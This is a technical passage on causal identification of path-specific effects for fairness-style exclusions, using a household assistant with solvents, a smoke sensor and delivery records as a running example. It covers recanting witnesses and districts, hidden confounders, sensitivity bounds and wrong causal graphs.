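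What a designer can compute depends on whether they have observational data, experimental data or a fully known model. Observational data, such as a survey of basements, smoke readings and deliveries, describe houses as they are. Experimental data describe what happens when somebody sets a variable, for example by putting solvents in houses chosen at random. A fully known model contains every equation and the distribution of the noise, so the designer can use it to answer any question about pathways. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (2021) describes seeing, doing and imagining as the rungs of a ladder. Even complete observational and experimental data, which correspond to the two lower rungs, are not enough to answer some questions about imagined situations.

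Suppose for now that the graph is right and the designer has measured every variable that influences two others. A large enough survey is then as good as an experiment, because houses that match on those common causes differ systematically only through the effects of the solvents. Getting from experiments to a full model is harder, because different models can produce the same experimental results. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, gives the example of an imaginary drug trial in which average health is 7.8 at a dose of 4 and 9.7 at a dose of 6. Alice took a dose of 4 and scored 5. The trial results fit two models that disagree about how she would have scored at a dose of 6. If people keep their rank when the dose changes, she would have scored 6.9. If the ranks reverse, so that the people who do worst on one dose do best on the other, she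 would have scored 12.6.

### What a survey can settle

We can sometimes compute the effect even though we never observe both S(1) and D(0) in the same household. In the original house, K affects the smoke sensor and the delivery records separately, and the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other. S(1) and D(0) are therefore independent, so we can multiply their probabilities. With the figures from the first version of the house, the sensor stays quiet in 98% of houses with solvents, and the records list solvent orders in 10% of houses without them. An assistant that followed the owner's rule would offer thinner in 0.98 × 10% = 9.8% of the houses with solvents, while the actual assistant does so in 88.2% of them.

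An auditor can learn from this how often a compliant assistant would make the offer, but not in which houses. Suppose a house has solvents and its records show solvent orders. In our equations, an error makes the records show the opposite of the truth, so these records must be accurate and would have shown no orders without the solvents. But it may be that a tenth of households always show solvent orders because of a neighbour, another tenth never do because the owner pays cash, and the rest have accurate records. Every survey and experiment would give the same figures as before, yet one in nine of the houses with both solvents and orders would have had the orders anyway. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (2013) makes the general point that several sets of equations fit any one probabilistic model and give different answers to counterfactual questions. An identifiable average is therefore enough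 to check an assistant across many houses, but correcting one household's records takes further assumptions.

### The recanting witness theorem

Sometimes even the average is out of reach. Avin and colleagues proved that this happens whenever some variable W, other than K itself, meets three conditions:

- An open pathway leads from K to W.
- An open pathway leads from W to the output.
- A blocked pathway also leads from W to the output.

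W is then a recanting witness, and in general no set of experiments on the variables in the graph can determine the effect. If there is no such variable and every common cause is measured, the effect can be computed from data.

Even unlimited experiments can't determine the path-specific effect, because each trial shows W's response to only one value of K. Experiments can measure how often W takes each value when K is 1 and how often when K is 0. The effect also depends on how the two responses are paired in the same individual, and these frequencies don't determine the pairing.

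In the AZT example, blocking the arrow from painkillers to survival causes no difficulty, because the block can move back to the arrow from AZT to headaches. The chance of survival with the block in place is

Σₕ P(survival with AZT and headache status h) × P(headache status h without AZT).

Each factor comes from an ordinary experiment. Suppose 40% of patients get headaches with AZT and 10% without it, and that among patients on AZT, 70% of those with headaches survive and 80% of those without. Total survival on AZT is 76%. With the pathway blocked, headaches stay at 10% and survival is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 80% = 79%, so AZT lowers survival by three percentage points through headaches and painkillers.

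If the arrow from antibiotics to survival is blocked, the effect can't be computed from data, because pneumonia is a recanting witness. The formula now includes the probability that a patient would have one pneumonia status with AZT and another without it. Suppose 30% of patients get pneumonia with AZT and 10% without, and doctors give antibiotics to exactly the patients who have pneumonia. If everyone who would get pneumonia without AZT would also get it with AZT, blocking the arrow leaves 20% of patients with untreated pneumonia. If no one would get pneumonia in both situations, it leaves 30%. A trial that gives each patient either AZT or no AZT can't show which case is true.

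### Two kinds of house that no experiment can distinguish

The basement example can also have a recanting witness. Let E be 1 if the house uses a lot of electricity and 0 if not, and suppose K affects the assistant's inputs only through E. Heavy use makes appliances run hot, which trips the smoke sensor, so S = E. A shopping service reads the electricity meter and orders supplies when use is high, so D = E. The assistant speaks up (Y = 1) when S and D differ and stays silent (Y = 0) when they match, so Y = S xor D. As before, the owner allows the pathway through S and forbids the one through D.

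Let U be a fair coin, tossed once for each house. In the first model, E = U, so solvents make no difference to electricity use. In the second model, E = U xor K, so solvents reverse the value of E. In this second model, half of the owners install a ventilation fan when they bring in solvents, and the other half switch off a heater.

| | E without solvents | E with solvents | Output with the forbidden pathway blocked, Y(S(1), D(0)) |
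|---|---|---|---|
| First model, U = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First model, U = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second model, U = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second model, U = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In both models, half of all houses use a lot of electricity, whether or not anybody puts solvents in them. An experimenter who sets E, S or D also gets the same results in both, because the models differ only in the equation for E. When nobody intervenes, S and D always match, so Y(0) is 0. The effect of K through S alone is therefore 0 in every house in the first model and 1 in every house in the second.

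The proof by Avin and colleagues uses noise with three equally likely values, so K affects E in both of its models. This avoids the possible objection that the first model above shouldn't have an arrow from K to E because K has no effect on E. Applied to the house example, their equations imply that two thirds of houses use a lot of electricity without solvents and one third do with them. In one model, solvents change electricity use in every house, raising it in some and lowering it in others, while in the other they lower it in a third of houses and leave the rest unchanged. With the same equations for S, D and Y, the effect through S is 1 in the model where every house changes and 1/3 in the other.

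Finer experiments don't solve this problem. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) considers experiments that change a variable only as one of its effects receives it, such as feeding the shopping service a false meter reading while the appliances run as usual. It assumes that a unit can go through each physical mechanism only once, since a patient who has taken a drug can't be returned to their earlier state. Under this assumption, it proves that even all such experiments together can't sample a counterfactual that needs the same variable under two different conditions. The blocked output needs both E(1) and E(0), so it can't be sampled. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) adds that a quantity these experiments can't sample also can't be identified from their results without stronger assumptions.

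The effect still has a definite value in each model. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) likewise separates what a counterfactual means from whether any available experiment can measure it. Some statisticians think untestable quantities have no place in causal analysis. De Lara cites Philip Dawid, who in 2000 called such claims "metaphysical" and wanted to restrict the field to questions about interventions. De Lara replies that people need counterfactuals to define harm and fairness to individuals. Dawid's worry matters somewhat in practice for exclusions, because an owner and a developer may be unable to settle a dispute over whether the assistant broke an unidentifiable rule.

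### The unknown part is outside the software

This uncertainty doesn't extend to the assistant itself, because a designer can feed it all four combinations of S and D and confirm that Y = S xor D. The assumption that each unit goes through a mechanism only once doesn't apply to a program, which the designer can rerun from the same starting state. A larger program has too many possible inputs to test them all, but the designer can still test any particular one.

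Raghavan and Bareinboim give two examples of this kind of access. In one, auditors suspect that a system that issues speeding tickets penalises certain car colours. Colour might also affect how fast people drive, because pedestrians and other drivers react to it. The auditors edit the video to change the car's colour but not its speed, and check whether the decision changes.

In the other example, a college screens applicants for admission with one model and for scholarships with another, and race affects both only through the name on the CV. The college wants to ensure that an admitted applicant who was refused a scholarship would also have been refused one if they had been of another race. In simulations, the researchers first penalised differences that appeared when they changed the name for both models together. Nearly half of the 1,000 resulting classifiers still had a disparity above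 5 percentage points. When they instead gave the two models CVs with different names and penalised the disparity directly, the classifiers nearly always met the requirement.

That worked because the name goes directly into the software, and the college controls that input. But information about solvents reaches the household assistant only through electricity use, the sensor and the shopping service, which the designer can't rerun.

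### Changing which pathways to block

Before giving up on a rule, a designer should check whether it has a recanting witness. The test is to repeatedly apply the two rules, described earlier for the AZT graph, that move or remove a block without changing the effect. Avin and colleagues prove that this process always reaches a point where neither rule applies. Given the assumption about common causes, the effect is identifiable exactly when every remaining block is on an arrow that leaves K. Each arrow out of K then carries only the actual value or only the baseline value, a condition that Steen and Vansteelandt describe as edge consistency. In the house with the electricity meter, the block on D → Y moves back to E → D and can't move any further, because E → S has to stay open.

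The designer can make the effect identifiable by moving the block one step further, to K → E, but the exclusion then also covers any influence of solvents on the assistant through the smoke sensor, which was the one use the owner wanted. Alternatively, the designer can open both pathways and accept that solvents may influence the assistant through the records. For AZT, the corresponding choice is either to block pneumonia's direct effect on survival as well or to stop blocking antibiotics.

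Treating all pathways through the witness alike works because their combined effect can be identifiable even when their separate effects aren't. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) shows this with a graph in which a treatment affects the outcome along four pathways: directly, through Z, through M, and through Z and then M. An analyst switches the pathways from treated to untreated one at a time and compares the outcome before and after each switch. This involves five nested counterfactuals, four of which are identifiable. The fifth isn't, because it requires Z to have its untreated value for the outcome but its treated value for M. Without it, the analyst can't separate the effect through Z alone from the effect through Z and then M, but can still compute their sum by switching both pathways together.

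Zhang and colleagues propose a different remedy for a decision-maker who wants to remove indirect discrimination but can't measure it. Their algorithm finds the inputs that lie at the end of forbidden pathways through a witness and disconnects them from the decision. In the house example, the assistant could no longer use the delivery records. This blocks the forbidden pathway without requiring anyone to know the size of the effect along it but, like removing any variable, it also discards permitted uses.

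Training on the old behaviour can bring the forbidden influence back, as with the earlier assistant that saw only smoke. A witness makes this easier because it affects both an allowed input and a forbidden one. Here S and D are both copies of E, so an assistant that no longer receives D can recover it perfectly from S.

### Adding an assumption about the equations

A designer who wants to keep the original exclusion can assume more about how the world works. Avin and colleagues mention that effects can be identifiable in linear models despite a recanting witness. When they are, the designer can estimate each arrow's coefficient separately and multiply the coefficients, as before.

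If the variables take only two values, it is enough to assume that K never changes the witness in one of the two directions. If solvents never lower electricity use, the first model must be right, because the share of houses with high use stays at one half and no decreases could offset any increases. The effect through S is then 0. In the version with three kinds of house, the share falls from two thirds to one third, so assuming that solvents never raise electricity use gives an effect of 1/3. An experiment could refute such an assumption by showing that the share moved the wrong way, but could not confirm it.

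Familiar equations can contain such assumptions implicitly. De Lara shows that a model which adds noise to an average response fully determines what would have happened to each individual, because everyone keeps the same rank. Such a model gives Alice 6.9, but the trial provides no evidence for that answer over 12.6. The earlier corrections of delivery records and test scores relied on the same assumption, since they kept each household's or applicant's noise unchanged.

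Under this remedy, the exclusion's wording stays the same, but what it excludes depends partly on the assumption. Two designers with identical data could make different assumptions and build assistants that behave differently in the same house, and neither could prove the other wrong. De Lara proposes a way to state the untestable choice separately from the testable part of the model, so that an analyst can change one without changing the other. The owner could then at least see which assumption he was being asked to accept.

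A simulator has the same weakness, though it is harder to see. It can run the same simulated house with and without solvents, keep the noise the same, and combine the resulting smoke reading and records. But a simulator tuned to match every experiment could still use either E = U or E = U xor K. The exclusion is then based on what would have happened in the simulator, which may differ from what would have happened in the house. This doesn't matter if the assistant works only in a simulated environment, because the program's equations are then the true ones.

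### Choosing an experiment somebody can perform

The remaining option is to redefine the exclusion in terms of an experiment. Robins and colleagues prove that a path-specific counterfactual is identifiable if and only if the results of a matching experiment on separate parts of the cause are identifiable. Splitting K doesn't help, because K has only one outgoing arrow. But the designer can split electricity use into the power that appliances draw and the figure that the shopping service receives. If the designer always sends the service a low reading, the sensor still responds to the appliances, but the records no longer respond to the solvents.

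Anyone can test this rule, and it gives the same average result in both models, but it is broader than the owner asked for. He wanted the records to be unaffected by solvents, and they are now unaffected by anything that changes electricity use, so the service will also miss supplies that the household needs. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the owner relies on the service. For many exclusions, having a rule that an auditor can check will justify the loss.

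Gong and Zhu's method, which draws new noise for the chosen pathway, would give an average effect of one half in both models of the house, because a new coin toss differs from the original toss half the time. One half is not the answer to the owner's original question in either model. Gong and Zhu also object that, under the usual definition, measuring an additional variable can make an identifiable effect unidentifiable, although more information ought to help.

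The house shows why this can happen. Suppose the designer never measures E and draws separate arrows from K to S and from K to D. The multiplication used for the original house seems to apply and also gives one half, but this answer is invalid because the multiplication assumes that nothing else links S and D, which always match in this house. Measuring E reveals the common cause that the calculation left out. The omission leads to a wider obstacle, which *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* (2019) calls a recanting district.

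## What do unobserved common causes do to the specification?

In the linear version of the house, storing solvents adds three orders to the delivery records. Suppose that income matters too. Half of all households are rich. Three quarters of the rich households keep solvents in the basement, but only one quarter of the others do. Rich households also place four extra solvent orders for a second home. If I is 1 for a rich household and 0 otherwise, the equation for the records becomes

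D = 3K + 4I + R.

A designer with no record of income will probably estimate the effect of K by regression, which here compares the average records of houses with and without solvents. Houses with solvents average 3 + 4 × 3/4 = 6 orders and houses without them average 4 × 1/4 = 1, so the regression gives a slope of 5. The solvents in the basement account for only 3 of those 5 orders, and the other 2 come from income, an unobserved common cause of K and D.

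The assistant's score is still S + 2D. If the designer replaces D with D − 5K, the forbidden pathway has an effect of 2 × (3 − 5) = −4 instead of 0. The allowed pathway adds only 2, so the assistant speaks up less in a house with solvents than in the same house without them, when a fire alarm should speak up more. An experiment that randomly assigned households to store solvents or not would give the correct slope of 3, because the assignment would not depend on income.

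### Removing influence and removing information

Subtracting 3K leaves 4I + R, which solvents don't affect. But the corrected records still carry information about K, because rich households are more likely to store solvents. If we ignore record-keeping errors, anyone who guesses "solvents" when the corrected record is 4 and "no solvents" when it is 0 will be right three times in four. The corrected records add 4 points more to the average score in houses with solvents than in houses without them, which is a spurious effect of the kind Zhang and Bareinboim define.

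Subtracting 5K makes both groups of houses average 1 and leaves the corrected records uncorrelated with K. Each corrected record still reveals whether the basement contains solvents, because the values are 2 or −2 in houses with solvents and 4 or 0 in houses without them.

To remove the information properly, the designer could replace each house's record with its rank among houses with the same K, breaking ties at random. Every rank is then equally likely in both groups, so the rank carries no information about K. However, storing solvents now changes a house's rank. A rich household without solvents has four orders, which puts it in the top quarter of its group. With solvents it would have seven, the same as three quarters of the houses that store them. On average, solvents lower a house by a quarter of the ranking, so this correction creates an influence while removing the information.

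If the designer has only K and D to work from, and there are no record-keeping errors, the only way to meet both demands is to ignore the records. If K does not influence the assistant through the records, the assistant can use them only as a guide to income, and income is evidence about K. If the designer also knows each household's income, subtracting 3K + 4I meets both demands, but it also removes the orders for the second home, which the owner never asked to hide. An owner who objects to the assistant acting on the basement should prefer the first correction, while an owner who fears that guests will work out what is down there needs the effect of income removed too.

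### Recanting districts

An experiment can deal with income because income links K to only one of the mediators. A hidden cause that links the two mediators is harder. Suppose the graph has the usual pathways, K → S → Y and K → D → Y, and something unmeasured influences both the smoke sensor and the delivery records. The blocked output combines S(1) and D(0), and the hidden cause may make them correlated in a way that no experiment shows.

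Shpitser (2012), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, gives the general condition. Two variables belong to the same district if a chain of hidden common causes connects them. To check an exclusion:

1. Remove K from the graph and keep only the variables that lead to the output.
2. Sort those variables into districts.
3. Look for a district that an open pathway from K enters at one variable and a blocked pathway from K enters at another, or at the same one.

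Such a district is called a recanting district. In the small graph above, {S, D} is one, because the open pathway enters it at S and the blocked pathway enters it at D. Shpitser proves that experiments can determine a path-specific effect if and only if the graph has no recanting district. If there is none, observational data can determine the path-specific effect if and only if they determine the total effect of K. A recanting witness is a recanting district with a single variable.

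In the house where income matters, S and D are in separate districts, so experiments can determine the effect through each. A survey that leaves out income can't determine these effects, because it doesn't determine the total effect of K. In the house with the electricity meter, unmeasured electricity use is a hidden cause of both S and D, so the small graph's effect is not identifiable. The two indistinguishable models of that house show this.

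Whether an effect along a particular pathway can be identified depends on which variables a hidden common cause affects, not on how strong it is. Shpitser uses the example of HIV drugs, which affect survival directly, through toxic side effects, and through whether patients keep taking them. Patients' unmeasured general health influences both side effects and survival. The effect through adherence is still identifiable because no hidden cause links adherence to side effects or survival, which puts it in a different district from them. If general health also influenced adherence, all three would be in one district, and even experiments would not be enough to identify the effect.

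Controlling for more variables in a regression can increase bias. If a treatment affects a mediator, and a hidden cause affects both the mediator and the outcome, then the treatment and the hidden cause become related among people with the same value of the mediator, as burnt toast and solvents did once the alarm had gone off. The treatment can then appear to have a direct effect on the outcome when it has none.

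An effect that data can't determine may still lie in a narrow range, and deriving that range is called partial identification. In the first version of the house, we multiplied 98% by 10% to find how often a compliant assistant would offer thinner in houses with solvents. If a hidden cause links the sensor and the records, we can't multiply, but a quiet sensor and solvent orders in the records must still occur together in between 8% (98 + 10 − 100) and 10% of those houses. That range is narrow enough for most purposes. In the house with the electricity meter, both shares are one half, and the same reasoning allows any effect from 0 to 1.

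### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

A designer who can't measure a hidden cause can still ask how much damage it would do at each assumed strength. This is called sensitivity analysis. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues did this in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) for Kusner and colleagues' example of law students' grades, with race as the protected attribute. The program predicted first-year grades using only the noise terms of earlier grades and admission test scores, which are what is left of each score after subtracting the estimated effects of its causes.

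In Kilbertus and colleagues' graph, earlier grades affect the test score. A hidden cause that raised both, such as help at home, would make a regression overstate that effect, and the program would then subtract the wrong amount. They therefore assumed a correlation between the noise terms for grades and test score, refitted the equations, and generated the record each student would have had with a different race. They measured unfairness as the average squared difference between the program's predictions from the actual and generated records.

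Unfairness rose quickly as the assumed correlation moved away from zero, changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. The researchers suspected that a slight misfit of the model caused the first rise and numerical instability the last. Negative correlations increased unfairness less than positive ones. The researchers repeated the analysis on the 2014 staff survey of Britain's National Health Service, predicting health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation. With three noise terms, the worst case isn't always the one with every correlation at its limit, because some combinations of correlations are mathematically impossible. They therefore searched for the worst case by gradient ascent.

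In both datasets, the fair predictor's unfairness stayed below that of ordinary predictors at every assumed strength, whether or not those predictors used race as an input. This comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because for the ordinary predictors Kilbertus and colleagues measured how far the predictions were from the fair predictor's, not how much they would change with a person's race.

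Their method also doesn't cover hidden causes that link the other variables to the protected attribute, as income links D to K. It covers only those that link the other variables to one another, and these do no harm in the linear house. S and D don't affect each other there, so a correlation between T and R leaves both slopes correct, and D − 3K is still what the records would have been. The linear equations avoid the problem of the recanting district only by assuming that solvents add exactly three orders in every house.

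*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) allows hidden causes that link the protected attribute to the outcome, to the mediators or to the attribute's measured common causes. It limits the strength of a hidden cause with a number, Γ. If the attribute has two values, learning the hidden cause may change the odds that someone has the attribute by a factor of at most Γ. A Γ of 1 means there is no such hidden cause. In the house, before we know a household's income, the odds of solvents are one to one. They are three to one for a rich household and one to three for any other, so Γ is 3.

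We can use this assumption to work out the possible effects of K on the records. Ignoring record-keeping errors, three quarters of the houses with solvents have seven orders and the rest have three, for an average of 6. We don't know how many orders the other houses would have if they stored solvents, but if Γ is 3, the share of them with each number of orders can differ from the share among the houses with solvents by at most a factor of three. Their average would be lowest, at 4, if a quarter had seven orders and the rest had three. If every house stored solvents, the overall average would therefore be at least (6 + 4)/2 = 5. By the same reasoning, if no house did, it would be at most (1 + 3)/2 = 2. The effect is therefore at least 3 orders and, by a similar calculation, at most about 5.7.

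The ranges that Schröder and colleagues derive are sharp, meaning that each end is the effect in some model consistent with the data and the assumption. In tests on synthetic data, the ranges contained the true effect as long as the assumed Γ was large enough. When the outcome is a program's prediction, the analyst needs ranges only for the mediators, because the program is known.

The data don't determine Γ. Schröder and colleagues suggest comparing the hidden cause with a measured one, for instance by assuming that it is at most twice as strong. Alternatively, an auditor can raise Γ until the range includes zero and ask experts whether a hidden cause that strong is plausible. Each new value of Γ used to require a new calculation. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (Javurek, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on synthetic data to predict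 both ends of the range in a single pass for a new dataset and any Γ. The model handles the average outcome of a treatment, not path-specific effects.

### How wide are the ranges on real data?

Rho and colleagues set no limit on the strength of the hidden causes. They assume a causal graph and measured variables that each take finitely many values. A hidden cause may be anything, but they prove that a limited number of values can represent it. For example, 17 values are enough when four yes-or-no variables share hidden causes. Their program repeatedly draws hidden values and equations that fit the data, calculates the fairness measure for each draw, and reports the middle 95% of 4,000 results.

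They applied it to COMPAS scores, counting a score above 5 out of 10 as high. The spurious effect of being African-American was between 23.5 and 27.7 percentage points. This range is narrow because their graph has no causal pathway from race to the score, so the spurious effect must equal the whole observed gap of 25.4 points, and the only uncertainty left is sampling error. This precision depends on whether the graph is right.

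Where the graph did include causal pathways, the ranges were wider. Being over 30 rather than younger changed the chance of a high score by between −0.4 and 9.8 points directly, and by between 5.1 and 24.3 points through prior offences. The spurious effect of age could be anywhere from −26.1 to 31.6 points.

Even these ranges may be too narrow, because they leave out the most extreme 5% of the draws. Javurek and colleagues point out that data can determine the two ends of a range but not where the truth lies between them. How often the draws land in each part of the range therefore depends on the program's starting assumptions about hidden causes. Rho and colleagues note that a user can instead approximate the full range with the smallest and largest draws.

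For effects on individuals, a range remains even if there are no hidden causes. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, ask what share of people a treatment makes worse off along each pathway. With M as the mediator and higher values of Y as better outcomes, the two shares are

- direct harm: P(Y(1, M(0)) < Y(0, M(0)))
- indirect harm: P(Y(1, M(1)) < Y(1, M(0))).

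The direct and indirect effects can offset each other. If half the population loses through the direct pathway what it gains through the indirect one, and the other half gains directly what it loses indirectly, then each pathway harms half of all people but the treatment as a whole harms nobody.

Yan and colleagues assume that the data determine how each of these outcomes is distributed across the population, but not how the outcomes are paired within one person. Suppose that 60% of people would score 10 or less with the treatment and 40% would without it. The treatment must then lower the scores of at least 20% of people from above 10 to 10 or less, so it harms at least 20%. If the figures were reversed, the treatment would raise the scores of at least 20%, so it could harm at most 80%. For each set of background characteristics, the method finds the cut-off (10 in this example) that gives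 the tightest limit, and then it averages the limits.

Yan and colleagues applied this to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that randomly offered housing vouchers to poor families. The outcome was adults' psychological distress, and the mediator was neighbourhood poverty. The estimated share harmed through neighbourhood poverty was between 4.2% and 93.5%, a range too wide to be of much use to a policymaker. The estimated share harmed in other ways was between 31.9% and 45.9%. Allowing for sampling error, they conclude that at least 27% were harmed in other ways, although the programme improved adults' mental health on average.

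The experimenters assigned only the vouchers at random, so something unmeasured could have influenced both where people lived and how distressed they were. If it did, the true share could lie outside these ranges.

### What can a rule demand when only a range is known?

One option is to require the estimated effect to be small, as if there were no hidden causes. Another is to require every effect in the range to be small, so that the system complies even in the worst case. For the house, we can compare the two options by finding the multiple of K that minimizes the largest possible forbidden effect. That multiple is the midpoint of the range.

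| Assumed Γ | Possible effect of K on the records | Best correction | Guaranteed limit on the forbidden effect (points) | Actual forbidden effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | D − 5K | 0 | −4 |
| 2 | 4 to 5.5 | D − 4.75K | 1.5 | −3.5 |
| 3 | 3 to 5.67 | D − 4.33K | 2.67 | −2.67 |

In the first row, the rule about estimates certifies an assistant whose estimated forbidden effect is zero but whose actual effect is −4. The second row shows that a worst-case guarantee can be false if its assumption is wrong, since the assumed Γ of 2 is too small. In the third row the guarantee holds, but the owner might not accept an effect of 2.67 points.

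To get a smaller limit, the designer has to make the assistant rely less on the records. If the score is S + w × (D − 4.33K), the forbidden effect is at most 1.33w. A limit of 1 point therefore requires a weight of 0.75 or less, down from the original 2, and a limit of zero requires the assistant to ignore the records, including the neighbour's orders and the second home. In general, the largest permitted weight is the limit divided by half the width of the range, so the assistant can make little use of the records when the range is wide or the limit is strict.

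Schröder and colleagues compared the two rules by training predictors on synthetic data with a hidden cause of the attribute and the outcome, then calculating the range of possible direct effects for each one. With no fairness rule, the range was 0.06 to 0.14. Training to make the estimate small gave 0.05 to 0.06, and training to make the worst case small gave 0.00 to 0.01. Results for the second predictor varied a lot over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the difference between the two rules is less certain than it appears from the averages.

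They also used an American survey of inmates to predict drug offenders' prison sentences. An ordinary predictor's sentences were much longer for non-white offenders than for white ones, whereas the worst-case predictor's were similar for the two groups. The comparison didn't include a predictor trained on the estimate alone, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from allowing for hidden causes.

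A worst-case rule about individual harm can forbid almost anything. If a treatment has no effect on anyone, outcomes have the same distribution with and without it. Comparing the distributions at any cut-off then puts no limit on the share of people harmed, which could be anywhere from zero to practically 100%. A rule that allows at most 5% in the worst case would therefore ban this treatment, unless background characteristics narrow the range. Yan and colleagues suggest choosing policies for their average benefit while limiting the possible indirect harm, but in the voucher experiment any limit below 93.5% would have ruled out the programme. Unlike a policymaker, a software designer can avoid this problem by making sure the assistant's program doesn't use D at all, which guarantees that nobody's output changes through D.

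An auditor can also declare a violation only if even the smallest effect in the range is too large. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* does this with a limit of 5% on the share of decisions that forbidden pathways change. It adds a simulated hidden cause, refits the model with that cause at several strengths, and takes the lower end of the confidence interval. For synthetic loan applicants with deliberate discrimination against women, the lower end was still about 21% at the greatest strength tested. On German Credit, the lower end never fell below 17.2%. These verdicts hold for the strengths tested, which the auditors had to choose.

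With the same limit of 5 points, the effect of age on COMPAS scores through prior offences exceeds the limit even at its smallest possible value, 5.1 points. The direct effect is between −0.4 and 9.8 points, so it could be above or below the limit. Whoever writes the exclusion has to decide in advance whether a system may run when this is uncertain. If it may, a developer gains nothing by looking for hidden causes, whereas a ban would give the developer of the household assistant a good reason to ask households about their income.

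## What happens when the causal model is wrong?

A designer can measure every common cause and still get the graph wrong. In the linear house, suppose that deliveries also trip the smoke sensor, because solvent tins give off vapour as couriers carry them past it. Each order now adds 1 to the smoke reading:

- D = 3K + R
- S = 2K + D + T
- Y = S + 2D

The owner forbids any influence through deliveries, so two pathways are now forbidden. K → D → Y still contributes 6 points and K → D → S → Y contributes 3 × 1 × 1 = 3, so the forbidden effect is 9 of the total 11. An analyst whose graph lacks the arrow from D to S counts only 6 points as forbidden. Subtracting 3K from the records that the assistant reads removes those 6 points but leaves the other 3.

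The analyst regresses S on K, gets a slope of 5, and takes this to be the effect of the solvents in the basement. Nothing in the calculations looks wrong. The analyst could discover the mistake by examining cash purchases, because solvents that arrive without a delivery raise the reading by only 2.

A pathway missing from the causal model is generally allowed by default. Even the sceptic's rule, which forbids every pathway until somebody justifies it, doesn't help here, because the missing pathway reaches the assistant through the smoke sensor, which the owner has already approved.

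*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* tested how errors in the causal graph affect an audit of synthetic loan applicants, whose gender directly affected approval. With the correct graph, the audit found that forbidden pathways changed 43.0% of decisions. Deleting the direct arrow from gender to approval lowered the figure to 1.2%, the same as for data without added discrimination. Adding an arrow that didn't belong raised it only to 44.5%.

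Extra arrows do less harm than missing ones because data can show that an arrow carries no effect, whereas nobody estimates an arrow that isn't in the graph. But extra arrows make the results less precise. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026), the outer limits for an effect were 0.01 and 0.41 with the true graph, −0.23 and 0.59 with one extra arrow, and −0.35 and 0.67 with two. The wider ranges contained the correct one but no longer showed whether the effect was positive. An extra arrow can also create a recanting witness in the graph where none really exists, so that a designer gives up on estimating an effect that the data could have determined.

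### Variables merged or split badly

A poor choice of variables can also hide an arrow. Suppose owners who store solvents order three more tins of solvent and three fewer bottles of water-based cleaner. If the designer's model contains only the total number of orders, K has no effect on that total, and the records seem to need no correction. But the assistant reads the individual order lines, where it can see the extra solvent. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, note that averaging over departments can likewise hide opposite biases.

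Splitting a variable can also go wrong. If the courier brings hazardous goods only on Thursdays, blocking the contents of deliveries but keeping their times fails, because the times also depend on K. The assistant can then infer from a Thursday parcel that solvents were delivered.

One advantage of coarse variables is that a smaller graph is easier to learn from data. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) uses this to train predictors when the analyst has only a partial graph over groups of variables. The method lists candidate sets of variables to adjust for, at least one of which is right for the true graph, and penalises the worst unfairness found with any of these sets. Its fairness criterion is an average with permitted variables held fixed, so it doesn't protect individuals.

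The method doesn't allow a grouping that creates a cycle. In the house where deliveries trip the sensor, merging K and S into one variable, "the basement", gives arrows in both directions between the basement and the records. Even without a cycle, arrows between groups leave out information about which variables are independent. If one cause affects the first member of a group and another cause affects the second, both causes have arrows into the group, even though they may share no effect.

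### The right graph with the wrong equations

Suppose the original graph is right, but solvents add six orders in houses with a workshop and none in other houses. Half of the houses with solvents have a workshop, and so do half of those without. A designer who assumes the same effect everywhere will estimate it at 3. If we ignore other noise, the corrected record D − 3K is then 3 or −3 in houses with solvents and 0 in houses without. The correction is right on average, but each corrected record still reveals whether the house stores solvents.

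*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* describes this as a mismatch between the model and the observations. If the fitted equation lacks a term, that term ends up in the noise inferred for each person, and the inferred noise then depends on the protected attribute. This can happen even if the model assumes that the hidden variable standing in for the noise has the same distribution for men and women.

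Chiappa and Gillam penalize such differences using the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the whole shape of two distributions and not only their averages. On the Adult data, they trained for 5,000 steps without the penalty and then switched it on. By 15,000 steps, the difference between men and women in the hidden variable for marital status had fallen by a factor of about 200. The distributions also became simpler, and the researchers couldn't tell whether this was necessary or a flaw in the method. On German Credit, there was little mismatch to remove.

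The penalty compares men as a group with women as a group, so it can miss leaks that balance out within each group. Suppose the designer adds workshops to the equation for D but still assumes that solvents have the same effect everywhere. The inferred noise is then 1.5 or −1.5, equally often in houses with and without solvents, so the penalty does not detect the leak. The corrected record is still 3 or −3 with solvents and 0 without. To catch this, the designer would have to compare men and women separately in houses with workshops and in houses without them.

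### A world that changes after deployment

A causal model that was right when the assistant was deployed can become wrong later. Suppose the shop switches to smaller tins, so that storing solvents now adds five orders instead of three. The filter still subtracts three, so storing solvents raises the score by 2 × 2 = 4 points through the records. If owners instead start buying all their solvents elsewhere, the filter subtracts three orders that nobody placed, and storing solvents lowers the score by 6 points. An assistant that never receives the records has neither problem, which is a good reason to prefer removing the records to correcting them where circumstances change often.

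*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* would require an institution to publish its causal graph before deployment and attach a digital fingerprint of that version to the record of every decision. This prevents the institution from switching to a more convenient graph after somebody complains. But the fingerprint remains valid even when the graph is outdated, and the proposal leaves compulsory periodic reviews to future work.

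### Graphs learned from data

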